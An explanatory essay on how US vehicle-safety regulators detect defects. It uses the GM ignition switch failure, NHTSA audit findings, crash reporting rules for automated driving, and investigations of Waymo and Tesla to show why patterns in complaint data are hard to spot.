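In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models, the ignition switch didn't hold the key firmly enough in the "run" position. A driver's knee or a bump in the road could turn the key to "accessory". That stopped the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash.

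Between January 2003 and the first recall in February 2014, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about these cars, along with about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports. Many probably concerned other faults, but some described this one exactly. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, in which she warned that "even with the slightest touch, the car will shut off while in motion".

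| Year | What NHTSA had | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A driver's complaint that the engine had stopped three times when a knee hit the keys | Contractors filed it under headlight switches, among other codes |
| 2007 | A state trooper's report linking the switch to airbag failure | Two employees reviewed the file but didn't record the link |
| 2007 | A report by NHTSA's own crash investigators on the same accident, suggesting the same link | The defects office didn't review it |
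| 2007 | A proposal to investigate airbag failures, citing four deaths | The panel declined it without recording why |
| 2010 | A crash investigators' report on another fatal Cobalt accident | Two employees read it, but neither reported the findings |
| 2012–2013 | 13 field reports on Cobalt airbags, possibly related to the switch | They read one before the recall, because their software couldn't open most of the others |

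The Wisconsin trooper had worked out the connection in February 2007 while investigating a fatal Cobalt crash. The key was in the "accessory" position, so the trooper searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off. The trooper concluded that the key had probably moved and kept the airbags from inflating. GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA but coded the accident as involving none of the vehicle systems on NHTSA's list. NHTSA staff later admitted they hadn't been sure when the airbags were supposed to inflate. The trooper had only one accident to explain, which may have made the relevant complaints easier to recognise.

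At the panel meeting that November, an airbag investigator argued that Cobalts and Ions drew airbag complaints at about the same rate as similar models. NHTSA's head of enforcement, who wasn't at the meeting, thought the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on". The office told the screener who had written the proposal to monitor the problem. The screener left in 2008, and nobody took over the monitoring.

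GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, by the auditors' count. By June 12, 2015, its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries. An investigation in 2007 would have come too late for some of these people and might not have found the cause, but NHTSA already had the trooper's explanation in its files.

### Switches from the salvage yard

Brooke Melton died in 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed in Georgia, and her parents sued GM. *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014), from NSPE, a professional society for engineers, reports that their lawyer, Lance Cooper, first worked with a mechanic who suspected the power steering, but tests ruled that out. In October 2012 Cooper contacted Mark Hood, an engineer who specialised in why parts fail.

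Early tests showed that a switch from a 2005 Cobalt turned more easily than a replacement from a dealer. Hood collected more switches from wrecked Cobalts in salvage yards, measured the force needed to turn each one, and compared X-rays. When he took the switches apart, he saw that the plunger that helps hold the key in position had changed. NBC News' *GM Changed Ignition Part Without Telling Drivers, Regulators* reports that the new plunger and spring together were only about 1.6 millimetres larger, but made it harder to move the key by accident. GM had kept the old part number.

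The unchanged number had also misled GM's own investigators, who could reasonably assume that early and late Cobalts had identical switches. If the later cars rarely stalled, the switch would have seemed an unlikely cause. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), drawing on the report of GM's inquiry, says that the company's investigation had been stuck for two years when its outside lawyers learned of the X-rays, which they called a "bombshell". The engineer responsible for the switch had approved the change in April 2006 but denied it to investigators in 2009 and again later under oath.

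A part number serves as a rough record of changes to a part, but the ignition switch's number did not reflect its change. This was common. *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist* (Amend, 2014) reports that carmakers had requested 120,000 engineering changes the previous year from Delphi, which made the switch, and that only 40% included a new part number. Many of the changes without new numbers were presumably harmless.

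Cooper could question GM's engineers under oath, but they initially denied that anything had changed. Hood showed that the switch had changed by comparing old and new parts, which was possible because old switches were still in wrecked cars. With a driverless car, outsiders may have no copy of the software it was running before its last update.

### One person and 330 complaints a day

NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 per working day. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, one employee screened them all and spent about half the day on other work. In an eight-hour day, that left about 45 seconds per complaint. He forwarded roughly 10% to eight advanced screeners, half of whom told the auditors they didn't consistently search all the complaints for similar problems. Searching was also difficult because drivers often named the wrong part, in 50% to 75%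 of complaints by the first screener's estimate.

The checks on manufacturers were just as weak. The office's director told the auditors that it relied on an "honor system". The office had never used its power to inspect companies' early-warning records. Manufacturers had to sort faults into 24 categories, though vehicles have more than 15,000 components. Some avoided the category for fires by writing "strange odor" instead of "fire". In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA staff asked another manufacturer about inconsistencies in its data. They took no enforcement action until October 2014, when the company admitted leaving out about 1,700 death and injury claims.

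Staff who interpreted the statistical tests had no training in statistics. The office hadn't worked out what results to expect when there was no defect, so it couldn't separate a real warning from chance. One test gave different results on different runs, and managers didn't consider this a problem. Three screeners assigned to airbags had no airbag training. One of them had been hired to work on child seats and had no engineering or automotive background.

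NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It also pointed out that 28 screeners, analysts and investigators had received about 1.6 million records over the previous decade, or about 5,800 per person per year. Their investigations had led to 1,889 recalls, so the office was catching many defects despite these failings, but nobody knows how many it missed.

### More staff, but late investigations

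NHTSA began keeping records of the panel's decisions and sending its crash investigators to the meetings. In 2016 it started reorganising the defects office into teams that each follow particular manufacturers instead of particular vehicle systems. This should make it easier to notice when an ignition fault causes an airbag failure. Staff in the main divisions rose from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021.

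Later audits found that many of the problems remained. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) reported that the defects office had written a training plan but hadn't carried it out. It later concluded that NHTSA had no adequate process for monitoring recalls (DOT Office of Inspector General 2018).

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that 33 of the 35 investigations it examined had missed their time targets. Preliminary evaluations, the first stage of most investigations, were supposed to take 120 days, but those in the 2018–2019 sample had been open for an average of 617 days. Staff also had to score each possible defect to deal with the most serious first, but 41% of the 182 cases under review had no score. In one case, staff decided not to investigate because they expected the manufacturer to act, but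 four months later the company couldn't remember discussing the problem.

Despite the extra staff, the number of new investigations barely changed, from about 23 preliminary and advanced investigations a year in 2015 to 2017 to 21 a year in 2018 to 2021. Manufacturers often agree to a recall before NHTSA opens an investigation, so this isn't necessarily a failure. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019. But outsiders can't check what happens in informal talks, especially when staff keep no notes.

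### Crash reports for automated driving

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or cars with systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the early-warning data weren't enough because they arrive only every three months, don't identify cars with automated systems, and can omit a fatal crash if nobody has blamed a defect.

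Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning of them, and some less serious crashes of driverless cars every month. Until June 2025, they had one day to report crashes that killed or hospitalised someone. NHTSA relaxed the deadline partly because its staff often took several days to follow up. It also stopped requiring reports of some crashes in which a car with driver assistance needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* argues that NHTSA should have strengthened the programme instead.

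NHTSA's defects staff use the reports to decide which crashes to investigate. Anyone can download a public version, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets companies ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without these fields, outsiders may be able to count crashes but not group them by cause.

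Some crashes never enter the data. A robotaxi company monitors its own fleet, but the maker of a privately owned car may not know that its driving system was on during a crash. After examining fatal collisions in San Antonio and Philadelphia, NTSB (2026), the federal board that investigates transport accidents, listed manufacturers' poor awareness of such crashes as a safety issue. Senator Markey's office also warned that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have alerted Tesla. The most serious crashes may therefore be among the most likely to be missing from the data.

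### Robotaxis that hit gates

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after 22 reports of crashes and possible traffic violations. Some of the cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. NHTSA had learned of collisions from Waymo's mandatory reports and of other incidents from other sources. It then demanded more information from the company.

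Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) says the company told NHTSA about nine more collisions with such barriers between February and December 2024. By December 26 it had installed software across its fleet that made these collisions much less likely. The following May it formally recalled the older software, which had been in 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, after 14 months. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) notes that none of the original 22 incidents had caused a reported injury.

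This was a much better result than in the GM case, though Waymo was already improving its software and might have fixed the problem anyway. The reports arrived soon after the crashes and described a distinctive kind of collision, and only one company could be responsible.

A similar investigation into Tesla has taken longer. It began in October 2024, when four mandatory reports prompted NHTSA to examine how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system performs in poor visibility (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In July 2026 NHTSA was still asking Tesla for information. Electrek found that Tesla reported a fatal November 2023 crash seven months after it happened and began work on a software update the next day. The delay would have broken the reporting rule only if Tesla had known about the crash earlier.

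The rule also misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, after a video from Atlanta showed one driving around a stopped bus. Waymo issued a recall that December, but Bot Mutiny (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, though people may also have been looking more closely by then. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

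### Finding a pattern

To compare companies fairly, a reader needs to know how much people use their products. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 10 in one million. The first has ten times as many crashes, but its rate is two per million miles, while the second's is ten. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size with their crashes, so readers can't calculate these rates from its public data alone.

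Even a correct rate can hide a defect if it combines different causes. In the GM case, NHTSA's airbag investigator adjusted for the number of cars. Suppose that ordinary models receive 20 airbag complaints per 100,000 cars, and a faulty switch adds three. The total of 23 looks unremarkable. But if an analyst counts only crashes in which the key was in the "accessory" position, and ordinary models have none, the three stand out. An analyst has to understand both airbags and ignition switches to know that these crashes are worth counting separately.

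The analyst also needs documents that companies wouldn't volunteer. The AI Incident Database's editors, for example, have no power to demand them. NHTSA does, but that power isn't enough by itself. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an advocacy group, found that NHTSA had requested and received from GM the records behind 17 of 19 death reports. Someone still had to recognise what those records meant.

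People who sue have a strong reason to keep looking, and can pay an expert to spend months on one accident. But they usually start only after someone has been hurt. Hood began comparing switches more than two years after Brooke Melton died. Hardly anyone would hire an engineer to investigate a minor accident, such as a robotaxi denting a gate.
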